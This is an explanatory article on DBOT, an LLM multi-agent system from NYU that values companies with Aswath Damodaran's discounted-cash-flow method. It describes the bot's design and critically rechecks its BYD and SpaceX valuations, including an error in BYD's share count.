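# The Damodaran Bot: Vasant Dhar's attempt to build an AI copy of a valuation expert

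## Damodaran's method and why Dhar wanted to automate it

The Damodaran Bot, or DBOT, is an AI system that estimates what a listed company is worth and writes a report supporting the estimate. Vasant Dhar and João Sedoc, researchers at New York University (NYU), designed it to value companies the way their colleague Aswath Damodaran does, and they published a description of it in April 2025. DBOT runs on large language models, which are trained to predict text, such as those behind ChatGPT.

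Dhar earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence in 1984 and has spent much of his career working on automated trading. In an interview with Sincere, *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*, he says he joined Morgan Stanley in 1994 to apply machine learning to the bank's own trading. In machine learning, a computer finds patterns in data without a programmer writing the rules. In 1998 he founded SCT Capital, a fund whose algorithms still trade every day.

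Damodaran teaches corporate finance and valuation at NYU's Stern School of Business, and people in the financial industry often call him the "dean of valuation". Almost all his work is public. His recorded classes are on YouTube and his spreadsheets are on his website. He started his blog, *Musings on Markets*, in September 2008, and by his count in *The AI Bogeyman is coming*, it has reached 720 posts and more than 3,000 pages. He charges nothing for any of this. He gives no investment advice, but he publishes his valuations of companies such as Nvidia and Amazon and buys or sells based on them.

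### Discounted cash flow

Damodaran distinguishes a company's price, which moves with the mood of the market, from its value. He estimates value with discounted cash flow, a standard method in finance. In *Valuation*, he defines an asset's value as the present value of the cash flows its owner can expect from it. Present value accounts for money due later being worth less than money in hand. If investors require 10% a year, then $110 due in one year is worth $100 today, and so is $121 due in two years. The riskier the cash flow, the higher the rate investors require. For a whole business, the rate is the cost of capital, a blend of the returns that shareholders and lenders require.

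The cash flow in question is free cash flow: what the company's operations produce after tax and after reinvestment in the business, but before any payment to lenders. For companies whose growth and profitability are changing, Damodaran forecasts it in three steps (revenue, then margin, then reinvestment), which come together in one formula:

**Free cash flow = revenue × operating margin × (1 − tax rate) − change in revenue ÷ sales-to-capital ratio**

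The operating margin is the share of revenue left after operating costs but before interest and tax, so everything before the minus sign is after-tax operating profit. The term after it is reinvestment, the money a company spends to grow by building factories, holding more stock or buying competitors. Damodaran estimates reinvestment from one ratio, the dollars of revenue that each dollar of capital brings in. An accountant would instead add up capital spending, subtract depreciation and add the change in working capital. As the blogger amackinlay (2017) explains, Damodaran's reinvestment figure is the forecast rise in sales divided by the ratio.

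Suppose a company's revenue grows 10% in the coming year, from 100 to 110. With an operating margin of 10%, it earns 11 before tax and 8.25 after tax at 25%. At a sales-to-capital ratio of 2, the extra 10 of revenue requires 5 of new capital. Free cash flow is 8.25 − 5 = 3.25.

Free cash flow is very sensitive to these inputs. If growth doubles to 20%, after-tax profit rises to 9 but reinvestment rises to 10, so free cash flow is −1. If growth stays at 10% but the sales-to-capital ratio is 5, reinvestment falls to 2 and free cash flow nearly doubles, to 6.25. Two companies with the same sales and margin can therefore have quite different values.

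A company has no fixed end date, and nobody can forecast its cash flows for ever. Damodaran forecasts them year by year for a limited period, usually ten years, and then adds a terminal value, a single sum standing for everything afterwards. With *r* for the cost of capital, *g* for the permanent growth rate and *n* for the last forecast year:

**Terminal value = free cash flow in year *n* + 1 ÷ (*r* − *g*)**

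**Value = the sum of each year's free cash flow ÷ (1 + *r*)ᵗ, for *t* = 1 to *n*, plus terminal value ÷ (1 + *r*)ⁿ**

Raising *g* shrinks the denominator, so without limits an analyst could make the value as high as they liked. Damodaran constrains this in two ways. In his class slides, he caps permanent growth at the growth rate of the economy, using the risk-free interest rate as a stand-in. He also requires the company to fund its growth by reinvesting earnings. Suppose a company earns $100 million after tax, its cost of capital is 10%, and its new investments also return 10%. With no growth, it is worth 100 ÷ 0.10, or $1 billion. To grow 3% a year, it must reinvest $30 million. That leaves $70 million, and the company is worth 70 ÷ (0.10 − 0.03), which is still $1 billion. Growth adds value only if new investments return more than the cost of capital.

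The result is the value of the operating business. Damodaran then adds cash and stakes in other companies, subtracts debt and the cost of employee stock options, and divides by the number of shares to get a value per share, which he compares with the market price.

Four company-specific inputs largely determine the valuation: revenue growth, operating margin, cost of capital and reinvestment efficiency (the sales-to-capital ratio). In *DBOT*, Dhar and Sedoc (2025) call these the value drivers.

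### The Ginzu spreadsheet

Damodaran does the arithmetic in an Excel file called the Ginzu, which NYU Stern hosts for anyone to download and change. He explains the name in a video from early 2024 that Coconote's *Excel Spreadsheet Valuation Guide* transcribes. Soon after moving to the United States, he saw a television commercial for Ginzu knives in which the salesman kept adding more knives to the package. He named the file after them because he had set out to write a simple spreadsheet but kept adding worksheets.

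A user needs only an annual report and, later in the year, a quarterly one to fill in revenue, operating income, debt, cash and a few other items. Damodaran says the next seven or so cells drive the value: growth and margin for the coming year, growth for years two to five, the margin the company will eventually reach and when, and how much revenue new capital will bring in. The other main inputs are a risk-free rate and a cost of capital. Other cells have defaults that the user can override. One sets the return on new investment after year ten equal to the cost of capital, on the reasoning that competitive advantages fade.

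In the video Damodaran values Amazon, which had revenue of $574 billion in 2023. He starts its cost of capital at 8.6%, the median for American companies, and lowers it gradually to 8%. He replaces the default on returns with 15% because he thinks Amazon's advantages will last. The spreadsheet yields $146.67 a share. The market price that day was $169, about 15% higher.

Damodaran asks users never to report that "the Damodaran model" valued a company at some figure, because whoever chose the inputs is responsible for the answer. Excel already did the calculation, so a bot that merely ran the Ginzu spreadsheet would have added very little. Dhar's bot would have to do the hard part, which was choosing the numbers for those few cells and defending them.

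### Stories to numbers

Damodaran bases his numbers on what he calls a story, a short account of what the business is and how it will develop. Every claim in the story must become an input to the valuation, and every input must be supported by part of the story. Dhar and Sedoc call this approach "stories to numbers" and treat it as the foundation of his method. Damodaran (2021) explains it in *My Valuation Journey* using his June 2014 valuation of the ride-hailing company Uber.

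| Claim about Uber | Input | Number |
|---|---|---|
| It is a car service for cities, competing with taxis and limousines | Size of the market | $100 billion in 2013, growing 6% a year |
| Being large in one city helps it there but not in the next city | Market share | 10% |
| As first mover it can keep taking 20% of each fare, and its costs are low | Operating margin | 40% before tax |
| It does not own the cars | Sales-to-capital ratio | 5.00 |
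| It is young and still working out its business model | Cost of capital | 12%, falling to 8% |
| It might not survive | Probability of failure | 10% |

At 6% a year the market would reach about $179 billion in ten years. A tenth of that is $17.9 billion in fares, of which Uber keeps about $3.6 billion, and a 40% margin leaves roughly $1.4 billion before tax. This profit forecast is based on the sentence about taxis, so a reader who doubts it can go back and check that sentence.

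Before he converts a story into inputs, Damodaran checks whether it is possible, plausible and probable. He thought Uber would probably win business in the urban taxi market, so he included that in his revenue forecast. He considered expansion into suburbs and car rental only plausible. Replacing private car ownership was possible, and he would count it only as an option that might pay off one day. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley objected that this was too narrow, since Uber could create demand where few people took taxis and could gain from networks that crossed borders. Damodaran then valued Gurley's story as well, which let the two men argue about specific inputs, the size of Uber's market and its share of that market.

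Damodaran had a low opinion of valuations that skip this stage. In the same 2021 slides, he lists the "Robo DCF" as a defective kind of valuation, which an analyst builds almost entirely from the latest financial statements and automated forecasts. He has argued for about a decade that valuations have become worse even as data and software have improved, because analysts have turned valuation into financial modelling. An automated Damodaran would have to avoid producing Robo DCFs.

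### Why long-term investing was hard to automate

Dhar sorts investing by how long the investor holds a stock, as he already did in a January 2016 interview excerpted in NYU Stern's *In an in-depth interview, Professor Vasant Dhar discusses robots* (2016). In the version he and Sedoc give in 2025, algorithms run high-frequency trading, where positions last less than a day. Algorithms and people share short-term trading, where positions last days to weeks, and people decide on investments that last months to years.

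He attributes the difference to the amount of data available. Speaking to The Motley Fool (2026), he borrows an example from the tennis player Roger Federer, who won about 80% of his 1,526 matches but only 54% of the points. A slight edge is enough if there are many points to play. A fund that trades one stock daily makes about 250 decisions a year and soon has a record a machine can learn from, whereas a fund that holds the stock for a year makes only one decision.

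If a machine could not learn long-term investing from examples, perhaps someone could write down the rules. Benjamin Graham and David Dodd made the first systematic attempt in *Security Analysis* (1934), which the investor Warren Buffett based his approach on. But applying the book requires judgment, and Dhar and Sedoc point out that nobody has turned it into an algorithm.

Dhar and Sedoc somewhat overstate their case when they claim to make long-term investing "systematic and backtestable for the first time." Systematic investing means applying a fixed procedure to many companies, and a backtest runs such a procedure on past data as if the investor had used it at the time. By their own account, funds have done both for thirty years with factor models, which explain a stock's return by features such as the company's size, its price relative to book value and the recent movement of its shares.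 Dhar and Sedoc object that these models capture only the surface of a company. News of a new competitor can change what a business is worth well before any of those features reflect it. The new part would be a fixed procedure for reading the news, forming a view of the business and valuing it accordingly.

Language models made that conceivable because they have general knowledge and can work with text, but they don't come with a particular expert's way of thinking. Damodaran's openness therefore mattered. Most professional investors keep their reasoning private, while Damodaran publishes the story, the inputs and the resulting value together, and explains in his lectures how he gets from one to the next. The size of this record is a little unclear. Dhar and Sedoc write of "thousands" of published valuations, but Dhar told Sincere that Damodaran might publish one or two a month. Even two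 a month since the blog began would be about 400 by the time of the paper, so "thousands" must either include a good deal of work from elsewhere or be a loose figure.

The same slow pace gave Dhar his practical motive. At two valuations a month, Damodaran would need more than twenty years to value the 500 companies in the S&P 500, the main index of large American stocks. DBOT needs a few minutes for each company, and Dhar and Sedoc estimate that it could value the whole index in a day. An investor could then compare every company's value with its price, or add up the values to judge whether the market as a whole is expensive. Valuing 500 companies at once also eases the shortage of data, because the valuations can be checked against later events much sooner than if they were made two a month. Some shortage remains because the outcomes still take months or years to arrive, and because share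 prices tend to rise and fall together, so 500 companies in one year provide far fewer than 500 independent tests. Dhar has since become more interested in having people ask the bot questions, such as how higher tariffs would change the value of Apple.

### From 2015 to the spring of 2024

Dhar first raised the idea with Damodaran in 2015, just after writing an article on whether people should trust their money to a robot. His answer was yes for short-term trading and no for long-term investing. He and Damodaran likewise concluded that copying Damodaran would be too hard.

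Dhar reconsidered after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He told The Motley Fool in December 2025 that he and Sedoc, who specialises in language models, had started work two years earlier, which would put the start around the end of 2023. Neither knew whether the project would work, and their first attempts failed.

The two professors give different accounts of what happened next. Dhar says he went back to Damodaran and asked whether a bot might now be feasible, and that Damodaran answered, "Sure, let's give it a shot". In a video of 28 August 2024, which Coconote's *Beat your Bot* (2024) transcribes, Damodaran says that Dhar phoned in the eleventh or twelfth week of the spring 2024 term to say that a Damodaran bot existed, and that he replied, "A what?" Damodaran spoke within months of the call and Dhar more than a year later, which is a reason to trust Damodaran's memory more,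 but he was also telling a good story to an audience. Dhar did not strictly need to ask, since the material was already public.

By Damodaran's account, Dhar told him by phone that the bot had taken in all his blog posts, books, valuations and recorded classes and was ready for a trial. Dhar proposed a contest in which the bot and one of the best students in Damodaran's class would value the same company. Damodaran had no result by late August, and he told his viewers that he dreaded either outcome. He would be headed for obsolescence if the bot did much better than his best students, and he would have to ask what he had been teaching if it did badly after absorbing everything he had taught about valuation.

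## How the bot was built

### Three simpler approaches

ChatGPT gave inconsistent investment advice when Dhar and Sedoc tested it in early November 2024. They asked whether it would buy the S&P 500, Microsoft, Google, the Chinese carmaker BYD and the chipmaker Nvidia, with a one-year horizon, and required a yes or no for each. It said yes to all but Nvidia, citing competition and the risk of a short-term market correction. Minutes later they asked again without requiring a yes or no, and it only listed the pros and cons of each investment. When they pressed it for a decision, it reversed its answers on Nvidia and BYD. They then made it set out the pros and cons before deciding, and its answer changed again.

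Dhar and Sedoc attribute the differing answers to the small changes in wording. But a language model's output is partly random, so even an identical question can get different answers, and a handful of queries is too few to separate the two causes. Either one would make a backtest unreliable, because rewording or repeating the question could produce a different record of trades. An estimate in dollars per share would also show how close the decision was, which a yes or no does not.

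They also fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on Damodaran's blog, which means they trained the existing model further on his posts. It wrote in his style, but its analysis was generic and its valuations were not credible. "It just didn't work," Dhar told The Motley Fool. The method failed partly because Damodaran's posts report the value he reached and explain his assumptions, but he does the calculation in a spreadsheet. A model trained to predict the words of his posts learns to write sentences that announce a value, and it can write one about a new company without calculating anything.

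Dhar and Sedoc came closer with "deep research" modes, in which a model plans a research task, searches the web, reasons over the results and writes a report. They asked two such modes, running on Google's Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI's o3-mini, to analyse companies in Damodaran's style. The reports were better than the fine-tuned model's, but their framing came largely from valuations that other people had already published, and their analysis of free cash flow was superficial. Adding cash-flow data to the planning stage helped little. Relying on other people's valuations defeats the purpose, because Damodaran values a company to find out whether the market has mispriced it, and published opinion is much of what the price already reflects.

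Dhar and Sedoc present all three attempts as steps towards DBOT's design, but only the fine-tuning clearly came first. DBOT was already writing reports on BYD in mid-October 2024, before the ChatGPT test and before OpenAI introduced its deep research mode in 2025. The other two attempts are better read as informal comparisons, since Dhar and Sedoc give no scores for any of the three.

### The agents

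Dhar told The Motley Fool that after the fine-tuning failed, he and Sedoc started over by listing the components of Damodaran's thinking, beginning with the Ginzu spreadsheet. In DBOT, a separate agent handled each component. Each agent was a language model with one limited task and instructions in ordinary English. Splitting the work let them test each part separately and choose a different model for each.

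| Agent | Task | Access to the spreadsheet |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | Directs the other agents | Can change inputs |
| Valuation | Enters the company's financial data and obtains a value | Can change inputs |
| Consensus | Collects analysts' forecasts | Can change inputs |
| Comparables | Collects data on similar companies | Can change inputs |
| Sensitivity | Varies the value drivers and observes the effect | Can change inputs |
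| News | Finds and summarises news that bears on value | Not specified |
| Plotting | Draws the charts | Not specified |
| Report writer | Drafts and checks the report | Can only read |

The valuation agent takes the company's latest balance sheet, income statement and cash flow statement from databases and adds economic data such as interest rates. The consensus and comparables agents provide outside reference points. For example, if the spreadsheet assumes a margin twice that of every rival, comparing the company with those rivals should reveal the discrepancy.

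The sensitivity agent changes the value drivers, checks the resulting value and changes them again. It can also work backwards from the market price. For example, a company might have no growth, revenue of $1,000 million, an operating margin of 10%, a tax rate of 25% and a cost of capital of 10%. It earns $75 million after tax and is worth 75 ÷ 0.10, or $750 million. If the market values it at $900 million, the agent can raise the margin until the spreadsheet also gives $900 million, which happens at 12%. The disagreement with the market is then about whether the business can earn a 12% margin.

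A valuation based only on company accounts and analysts' forecasts would be the "Robo DCF" that Damodaran complains about, and the news agent is the main safeguard against that. It searches the *Wall Street Journal*, the *Financial Times* and other outlets for news of the company, its industry and any relevant politics. It reads the headline first, then the headline with the first paragraph, then the full article, and at each pass it assesses how much the news matters for valuation. Dhar and Sedoc modelled this on how human analysts read. The agent presumably reads less irrelevant text this way, but it could miss an important fact under a dull headline.

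The plotting agent writes a short Python program to draw the chart. The report writer consists of two agents, a Writer that drafts the report and a Critic that looks for unresolved points, checks the data and sources, and keeps the report to a suitable length. The Critic is also a language model, so it may miss the kinds of mistakes the Writer makes.

Other developers had already built a financial analyst out of several agents. One example is FinRobot, from 2024, whose reports Dhar and Sedoc consider too generic to trust. DBOT differs in following one expert's method. Every agent except the news agent receives Damodaran's explanation of the Ginzu spreadsheet, taken from a video. His past valuations play a small part. Gradient Flow's *Teaching Machines to Value Companies Like a Wall Street Legend* describes an early "version 1.0" in which language models process his blog posts and teaching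 materials, but the algorithm that Dhar and Sedoc published has no step that consults them. The published design relies only on the spreadsheet, the video and whatever the models absorbed about Damodaran in their general training.

### Why the spreadsheet does the arithmetic

In DBOT, language models choose the inputs and the spreadsheet calculates the value from them. The same inputs always give the same value, so anyone who has them can check the arithmetic or change one input to see how much it matters. Neither was possible with the fine-tuned model, which generated values as text without calculating them.

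The spreadsheet does the arithmetic exactly, but if an agent enters 10% growth for a company that will grow 3%, the value per share will be wrong. The agents have to make the choices that Damodaran makes by judgment, and Dhar and Sedoc describe only in outline how they do so. One sample prompt reads, "Based on the current spreadsheet, calculate the value drivers for the stock." It gives no rule for estimating a growth rate, so the model has to find one in Damodaran's explanation or in its general knowledge.

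The report writer has read-only access to the numbers, so it can't adjust them to suit its argument, but it can still interpret them in different ways. When Dhar and Sedoc pushed DBOT to write both a bullish and a bearish report on BYD, it produced convincing versions of each around the same numbers. This design also partly reverses Damodaran's order of work. He begins with a story and derives the inputs from it, whereas DBOT's writer receives finished inputs and must fit a story to them. News can change the inputs along the way, but no agent has the job of writing the story first.

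### The algorithm

Dhar and Sedoc set out the whole procedure in an appendix. Write *I* for the spreadsheet's inputs, *f* for its calculation and *v* for the resulting value, so that ***v* = *f*(*I*)**. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. A language model turns the company's data into a first set of inputs *I*, and the spreadsheet calculates *v*.
2. The model revises *I* five times, in light of the market price, a sensitivity analysis, analysts' consensus, comparable companies and the news, in that order. The spreadsheet recalculates *v* after each revision.
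3. The model looks at the current *I* and *v* and chooses one of those five steps to repeat. The spreadsheet recalculates *v*, and the model chooses again.
4. The loop ends when *v* settles or when the model chooses to stop.
5. The report writer turns the final *I* and *v* into a report.

The fixed first pass imitates Damodaran, who starts with a broad question about the business and then tests his numbers against the market and under different assumptions. DBOT has a step like his testing but none like his opening question.

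DBOT uses the market price as a reason to revise its inputs, which can make comparing its estimate, *v*, with that price less useful to an investor. The estimate in its published BYD report was still far above the market price, so DBOT does not simply adopt the price. Recording *v* after each revision would show how much the price influences it, but Dhar and Sedoc publish only final values.

Rebuilding DBOT from the code in the appendix would also be difficult. Taken literally, the code stores each new value but discards the revised inputs behind it, so every revision starts again from the original inputs. After the loop, another line generates the inputs again from the company's raw data, and the report uses those, so neither the first pass nor the loop would affect the published value. According to a comment in the code, each step of the first pass does update the inputs, so this is probably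 loose notation and not how the system runs. The code also sets no threshold for when *v* counts as settled and no limit on the number of rounds.

### Leaving the next step to the model

In the loop, the model follows a prompt something like "call the most appropriate agent". It uses the gap between *v* and the market price, along with the agents' results from the previous round, to pick what seems the most interesting way to explain the gap. That might mean going back to the news for a carmaker facing new tariffs, or looking again at competitors for a company with unusually high margins.

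Dhar entered the field when people had to write such rules by hand. He told The Motley Fool that he decided to make AI his career as a student in Pittsburgh, after watching a medical program called Internist question an expert and reach the correct diagnosis. Such programs relied on heuristics, rules of thumb that direct attention to the promising parts of a problem. Their builders had to extract these rules from experts, which was slow, and the resulting systems were hard to maintain. DBOT's designers did not have to work out every circumstance in which a valuer should reread the news, because a language model can make a reasonable choice without a rule for each case.

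In exchange, they "abdicate control of attention" to the model, which they count among the "gifts and risks" of general-purpose AI. Nobody can say in advance which steps DBOT will take for a given company. Two runs can take different steps and end with different inputs, and the model may stop before it has looked at something important. A settled estimate is only weak evidence that the model has looked at everything important, because *v* would also settle if the model kept repeating a check that produced nothing new.

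There is some evidence that this mattered in practice. Gradient Flow reports that version 1.0 could give different outputs from identical inputs, and that the team planned better control mechanisms to reduce this. Its valuations fell within 50% of market prices, so it might value a share trading at $100 anywhere from $50 to $150. The article doesn't separate variation caused by the choice of steps from variation in the inputs that the agents picked. Running the five steps in a fixed order several times and comparing the results with those of the loop would help to separate them. Dhar and Sedoc leave better control mechanisms to future research, although by April 2025 they were describing DBOT's valuations of BYD as stable.

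### Replaceable models and later versions

Dhar and Sedoc treat the language models as "pluggable modules". They built DBOT with OpenAI's GPT-4o series but suggest that another model, such as Anthropic's Claude Opus, might write better reports. By April 2025 they had also tried GPT-4.5, Gemini 2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and noticed better reasoning, though they give no measurements. All of these models are now old, but the spreadsheet and the division of labour do not depend on them, so DBOT can improve with newer models without a new design.

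Replacing a model complicates backtesting. A fair test on past data can use only information available to investors at the time, and Gradient Flow notes that the team would have to manage "knowledge leakage". A model trained on text from 2025 has been exposed to news that Nvidia's shares soared in 2023 and 2024, which could influence the growth rate it chooses for Nvidia when tested on data from early 2023. Newer models are generally trained on text about more recent years, which leaves less history for a clean test. A new model may also choose different inputs from the old one, in which case the old model's record is weak evidence of how the current system will perform.

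Dhar and Sedoc do not appear to have published a revised description of the bot. The copy of their paper that the project hosted in March 2026 still had the April 2025 text. Dhar's own remarks suggest that the system has changed, however. The April 2025 algorithm takes only a company's name, stock-market symbol and data, but in his 2026 interview with Sincere, Dhar says that the user gives DBOT a specific investment thesis and asks it to value the company on that basis. The thesis lets a person supply the story, which no agent in the April 2025 version was assigned to write.

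This also suits Dhar's growing interest in what-if questions. In his May 2026 essay *What Does it Mean to Be Human?*, he expects DBOT's more obvious impact to come from letting an analyst run many scenarios for every company in the S&P 500.

The reports now include a table comparing DBOT's four value drivers with those implied by the market price, so that investors can judge which look more reasonable. However, many combinations of assumptions can produce the same price. In the example of the company with no growth, a market value of $900 million could imply a margin of 12%, or the original margin of 10% with a cost of capital of about 8.3%. Analysts' forecasts would narrow the possibilities, but Dhar did not explain to Sincere how DBOT chooses among them.

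## Testing the bot's valuations: BYD and SpaceX

### The BYD report

The one full DBOT report that Dhar and Sedoc include in their paper values the Chinese carmaker BYD. It dates from 4 November 2024. DBOT estimated that each share was worth 420.60 when the market price was 253.60, which amounts to a recommendation to buy. In its account of the business, BYD keeps growing but more slowly, as price wars and tariffs bite, and larger scale and new European factories eventually raise its margins. The valuation starts from annual revenue of 682,292 million and uses these inputs:

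| Input | Next year | Years 2–5 | Years 6–10 | After year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue growth | 10% | 7% | Falls to 4.37% | 4.37% |
| Operating margin | 5% | Rises to 6.67% | 7% | 7% |
| Tax rate | 17.07% | 17.07% | Rises to 25% | 25% |
| Sales-to-capital ratio | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.6 | Not used |
| Cost of capital | 8.89% | 8.89% | Falls to 8.70% | 8.70% |

The report contains enough figures for anyone to redo the calculation. Dhar and Sedoc did not publish the recalculations given here.

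On these inputs, BYD's free cash flow is negative for four years. In the first year it earns about 31 billion after tax but has to invest about 44 billion to support the following year's growth. The ten years together add only 41.092 billion to the present value. The terminal value adds 346.028 billion, which is 89% of the 387.120 billion that DBOT estimates for the operating business.

DBOT keeps the Ginzu default that new investment after year ten earns only the cost of capital, so the terminal value is after-tax profit divided by the cost of capital. Revenue in year eleven is about 1,337 billion. A 7% margin and 25% tax leave a profit of 70.2 billion, and dividing that by 0.087 gives 807 billion, which matches DBOT's figure. The ten annual cash flows also add up to DBOT's total, provided that BYD invests a year before the extra revenue arrives. The spreadsheet's calculations are therefore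 correct. The mistakes are in one of its inputs and in what DBOT wrote about the results.

### The missing shares

DBOT started with the value of the operating business, subtracted debt of 46,886 million, and added cash of 91,735 million and a net 29,849 million that it did not itemise. This gave an equity value of 461,817 million, or 420.60 per share for 1,098 million shares.

BYD had far more shares than that. In a notice from early November 2024, BYD (2024) reported 2,909,265,855 shares, of which 1,811,265,855 were A shares, which trade in mainland China, and 1,098,000,000 were H shares, which trade in Hong Kong. DBOT had valued the whole company but divided by the Hong Kong shares alone. Dhar and Sedoc do not explain where the count came from, but it may have come from a database entry for the Hong Kong listing.

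Dividing by all the shares gives about 159 each. The market price was then some 60% above the estimated value, and "buy" becomes "sell". DBOT did not specify the currency of the price, but this hardly matters: if 253.60 was in Hong Kong dollars, it was still around 230 yuan. (Recent prices are not comparable with any of these figures, because BYD (2025) proposed tripling the number of shares in April 2025.)

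The report also contains smaller errors. Its valuation table uses dollar signs, but the amounts must be in yuan. BYD's *Annual Report 2024* gives revenue of 602.3 billion yuan for 2023 and 777.1 billion for 2024, and DBOT's starting figure lies between them. In dollars, that figure would be about seven times BYD's actual sales. DBOT also wrote that revenue in 2023 was 662.6 billion yuan, which is 10% too high. It forecast 10% growth for 2024, so it may have presented its forecast as the previous year's result. It gave the target margin as 7.75%, although the valuation uses 7%. It also wrote that the sales-to-capital ratio improves after year ten, but the total only adds up if the improvement starts in year six. DBOT's Writer agent misreported these numbers, and its Critic agent did not catch the mistakes.

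Dhar and Sedoc write that they found "no errors" in the report, but they advise readers to examine machine-written text very carefully. They also mention that BYD's shares had risen considerably by April 2025. One stock's rise over five months is very weak evidence, and the recommendation to buy depended on leaving out 62% of the shares.

That does not make 159 the right value, because other inputs look too pessimistic. BYD's 2024 revenue was already above the 751 billion that DBOT forecast for the year after its base year. The interest rate matters more. DBOT used 4.37%, about the yield on ten-year US government bonds at the time, but cash flows in yuan should be valued with a yuan rate, and ten-year Chinese government bonds yielded only a little over 2%. Lowering the interest rate, the cost of capital and permanent growth by 2.25 percentage points each raises the value from 159 to about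 237. The earlier correction turned a buy into a sell, but 237 is fairly close to the market price, which removes most of the case for selling.

### A sensitivity table that varies only one year

DBOT's report includes a table meant to show how much the value depends on the assumptions. The table covers revenue growth from 5% to 12% and operating margins from 6% to 8%, and its 40 values range from 417.54 to 468.50. DBOT concluded that the valuation showed "strong resilience".

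DBOT's estimate of 420.60 is not among the table's 40 values, because the table starts at a margin of 6% and DBOT had assumed 5% for next year. At 10% growth, each half-point of margin adds about 6.79 to the value. Lowering the margin from 6% to 5% would therefore reduce the value from 434.18 to 420.59, which matches DBOT's estimate apart from rounding. This match implies that the table changes only next year's growth and margin, not the long-term forecasts. In all 40 cases, growth returns to 7% in year two and the margin reaches 7% in year six. The case that DBOT called conservative, with 6% growth and a 6% margin, assumes a higher margin for next year than the 5% in its main forecast.

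Next year's results contribute little to the value, most of which comes from after year ten. If the long-term margin is 6% instead of 7%, the value falls from 420.60 to about 343, a drop of 78 that is larger than the whole range of the table. If the margin never rises above 5%, the value is about 265, barely above the market price, even with DBOT's mistaken share count. A table that varied the long-term margin and the cost of capital would have shown investors that the recommendation depended on a recovery in profitability that BYD had not yet achieved.

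### Stable values and the 50% figure

Dhar and Sedoc ran DBOT on BYD several times in October and November 2024. They describe the valuations as "remarkably stable" and above the market price, but publish only the one from 4 November. The text of the reports did change: one from mid-October was titled "BYD: The Rise of the Dragon in the Electric Vehicle Market", while later titles were more cautious, as the American election approached and tariff threats filled the news.

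A steady value is not obviously a good sign here. DBOT may have accounted for the tariffs and estimated that they would make little difference to BYD's cash flows. Or the news may have changed the prose but not the spreadsheet, which would be a failure to follow Damodaran's "stories to numbers" method. The inputs from each run would show which happened. Stable estimates could also share the same mistake. If DBOT used the same share count every time, each estimate was about 2.6 times too high, and all of them could be stable and above the market price for that reason.

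Dhar and Sedoc say that small changes in a prompt do not alter DBOT's decisions, though they report no test of this. Their claim is hard to reconcile with Gradient Flow's account of version 1.0, which could give different outputs for identical inputs. The two accounts probably concern much the same system, since one of Gradient Flow's sources is an interview with Dhar, The Data Exchange's *Building the Future of Finance* (2024), released ten days after the BYD report. Both could be true if DBOT's valuation of BYD happened to be stable, or if the outputs varied mainly in wording. Running DBOT twenty times on the same company and publishing every value would largely settle the question.

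Gradient Flow's other figure, that valuations fell within 50% of market prices, does not fit the BYD report, where the estimate was 66% above the price. (With all the shares counted, it would have been 37% below.) More importantly, closeness to the market price is the wrong measure for a copy of Damodaran, because a program that just repeated the market price would score perfectly. If a share trades at $100 and he thinks it is worth $60, a bot that copies him accurately will be 40% away from the price.

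To measure how closely DBOT matches Damodaran, Dhar and Sedoc would need to run it on companies he has valued, using only what he knew at the time. They would also need to compare the value drivers as well as the final values, since a growth rate that is too high can offset a margin that is too low. The market price would still serve as a minimum standard. If the price is usually closer to Damodaran's value than DBOT's estimate is, the bot has not captured his judgment.

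### SpaceX

DBOT misses that standard in the one direct comparison that Dhar has described, a valuation of SpaceX. Elon Musk's rocket company also owns the satellite internet service Starlink and, since February 2026, the AI company xAI. Dhar told Sincere that Damodaran had valued SpaceX at around $1.2 trillion, while DBOT had valued it at roughly $600 billion, half as much. The company went public in June 2026 at a price that valued it at $1.77 trillion, according to Morningstar's *SpaceX rally continues, expanding sky-high valuations* (2026). That was about one and a half times Damodaran's value.

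Dhar attributes the gap to DBOT's closer analysis. He said DBOT examined the rocket, Starlink and AI businesses separately and found too much uncertainty in AI, which needs enormous spending for an unclear return. He said Damodaran took the company's numbers more at face value.

Damodaran's explanation only partly supports this. He first valued SpaceX from leaked figures, then revalued it when the company published its prospectus. In *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation* (2026), he writes that the company's estimate of a $26 trillion market for its AI business "borders on fantasy", and he puts that market at $3 trillion to $4 trillion. He also cut the AI business's long-term operating margin from 45% to 25%, because competition and the cost of running the models were already reducing its profits. But he doubled its target revenue from $80 billion to $160 billion because SpaceX clearly meant to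 sell AI to businesses. In an interview later that month, Excess Returns' *Full Transcript*, he said of those plans, "I took them at their word."

His changes nearly cancelled out. A 45% operating margin on $80 billion of revenue yields $36 billion in profit, while a 25% margin on $160 billion yields $40 billion but requires more investment. His value for the operating business rose only from $1.21 trillion to $1.22 trillion. The total reached $1.3 trillion mainly because he added the $75 billion that SpaceX expected to raise from the offering.

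These figures also suggest that doubts about AI cannot explain the whole gap. If the AI business earns $40 billion before tax in ten years, it would earn $30 billion after tax at 25%. At Damodaran's long-term cost of capital of 8.25%, and with no value added by later growth, that profit would be worth about $364 billion then and roughly $160 billion today, before subtracting the investment needed to reach it. More generous assumptions about later growth might double the figure. DBOT's estimate was some $600 billion below Damodaran's, so it must also have used lower forecasts for rockets or Starlink, used a higher cost of capital, or subtracted years of AI spending that never pays off. DBOT's table of value drivers for SpaceX would help show which, but Dhar gave Sincere only the total.

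It is also unclear whether DBOT and Damodaran started from the same information and assumptions. Dhar did not say whether DBOT had the prospectus, nor did he describe the investment thesis it received. A pessimistic thesis would produce a low value even from a faithful copy of Damodaran.

An estimate of $600 billion is not absurd. Multiples.vc's *Is SpaceX worth $1.75 trillion?* cites an estimate of $780 billion from Morningstar's analysts. Damodaran told Excess Returns that his inputs were uncertain enough for $2 trillion to be possible, and he prefers to present a range of values with their probabilities. But DBOT was meant to reason as Damodaran does, and by that standard missing his value by half is a failure unless he would accept its reasoning. Whether the lower estimate was better depends on cash flows that are years away, so it can't yet be judged from the share price. Within days,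 the price had risen enough to value SpaceX at about $2.64 trillion, even further from both estimates.

### The student contest and the missing backtest

The student contest that Dhar proposed in 2024 might have provided better evidence. Gradient Flow later wrote that a broader comparison was under way, including valuations by students and Damodaran. The April 2025 paper reports no results, and neither professor appears to have published any since. A contest over one company would have shown little anyway. Damodaran would need to grade many valuations without knowing which were the bot's. Dhar and Sedoc also assert that most people cannot tell a DBOT report from a professional analyst's, but they describe no experiment to support this.

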